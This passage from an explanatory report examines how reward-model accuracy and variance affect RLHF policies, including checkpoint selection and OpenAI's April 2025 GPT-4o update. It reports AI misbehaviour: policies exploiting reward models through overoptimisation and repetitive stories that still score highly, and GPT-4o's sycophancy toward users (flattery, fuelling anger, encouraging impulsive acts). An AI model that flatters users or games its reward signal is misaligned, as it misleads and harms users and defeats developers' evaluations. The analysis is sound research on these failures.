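| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Using UltraFeedback responses for a quarter of the prompts raised accuracy on those responses by 10 points and lowered accuracy on the policy's own responses by 0.4 points. A developer who looked only at UltraFeedback accuracy would have chosen the last model, which was the worst at judging the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile led to poor policies and tended to cause overoptimisation.

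They also compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward model with a reward variance of only 0.111. The policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate models. Across all six models, the true gain after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is not a general rule, since there were only six models and they had compressed one on purpose. In longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with the less accurate models and could fall.

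High variance is not enough either. In a comparison of four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

Conflicting preferences could slow a policy's learning, because they narrow the score gaps, which reduces reward variance. If a reward model trained on mixed data gives wide gaps in mathematics and narrow gaps in chat, a policy trained on the raw scores would probably improve faster in mathematics, even if the reward model were equally accurate in both. Tanwar and Atanasova found smaller gaps in their mixed models, which makes this plausible.

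### Which errors affect a policy

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, compared 13 reward models on each of four policies. None of the several versions of accuracy they tried had a correlation above 0.4 with the gain in true reward, and some correlations were negative.

This is partly because accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, even though some affect the policy more than others. An error about a response the policy rarely writes has little effect. A wrong ranking also tends to do little harm if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because training does not usually make that response more likely. Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy to ignore such cases, which usually made it a better predictor, though still a weak one.

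Some reward model errors help the policy learn. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a far more common response has 0.8, and all the others have −1. With correct rewards, the policy first concentrates on the common response and can take a very long time to move to the best one. If the reward model wrongly gives the common response −1, the policy reaches the best one sooner.

Giving partial credit for several criteria can cause a similar delay. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two checkable constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. In some runs where one constraint was much easier to satisfy, giving half the reward for each constraint led the policy to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both let it learn both. In other runs, partial credit worked better. By analogy, a reward that adds points for formatting to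 points for correct facts could leave a policy writing well-formatted but wrong answers for a long time, because formatting is easier to learn.

How well accuracy predicts policies' results also depends on the test. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports results for policies trained with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, accounted for less than 10% of the variation in those results, while accuracy on another benchmark, CARE, accounted for more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between generative reward models' accuracy and the results of policies trained with them, though the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. A score that also considered the models' written reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with the policies' results.

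### Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether the most accurate checkpoint in a training run also leads to the best policy. The 4-billion-parameter reward model compares two stories and writes out its reasoning before choosing one. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and used each one to train a policy by having the checkpoint choose between pairs of the policy's latest stories. Accuracy was 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier checkpoint led to the better policy.

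Similarly, reward models that reasoned first were more accurate at every size than those that answered directly, but the latter led to higher peak policy ratings in seven of eight comparisons.

These ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, not from people. When the researchers had a different model compare some of the stories, it chose those from the direct-answer policies in only 42 of 80 cases. Policies could also get high ratings while writing repetitively. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct-answer policy at its peak had the same opening line. Raychev and colleagues didn't measure how much the results vary between training runs, so the result for the two checkpoints needs repeating.

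None of these experiments tests whether steadier accuracy during reward model training leads to a better policy. The reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so earlier fluctuations in its accuracy affect the policy only through the checkpoint the developer keeps. If accuracy swings widely between checkpoints, a developer who stops at a fixed step may get a poor one by chance. Testing whether steadiness improves the policy would require training policies with checkpoints from steady and unsteady runs, over several random seeds.

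### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

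OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It says that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

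As a hypothetical example, suppose a flattering response scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the main signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. The flattering response's total is 0.7 points lower when the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, but 0.2 points higher when the weights are 60% and 40%. It ranks above the candid response once user ratings have more than a third of the weight, even though neither signal has changed.

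The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The user trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measures could easily share the bias of the new reward signal, so they were not an independent check on it.

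OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the problem and then restored the previous version of the model. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and give feedback. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its core training techniques.

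This case involved combining separate reward signals, which is related to but different from mixing preference pairs within one reward model. Developers can track separate signals and change the weight of each directly. Within one reward model, the balance depends on the proportions of the labels and on which differences are easiest to learn, so developers have no explicit weight to adjust. With either approach, a new source can look useful by itself and still change which response scores highest once developers combine it with the others.

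OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The explanation is plausible, but the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the new user-ratings signal. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the problem that signal caused.

Technical reports from 2026, such as those on DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, show which graders developers choose for large models. But if a developer keeps its preference data private and publishes no control run, readers can't tell whether a particular grader or data mix improved the policy. Alibaba's comparison of policies trained with and without WorldPM is stronger evidence because it includes a control, even though the preference data are private.
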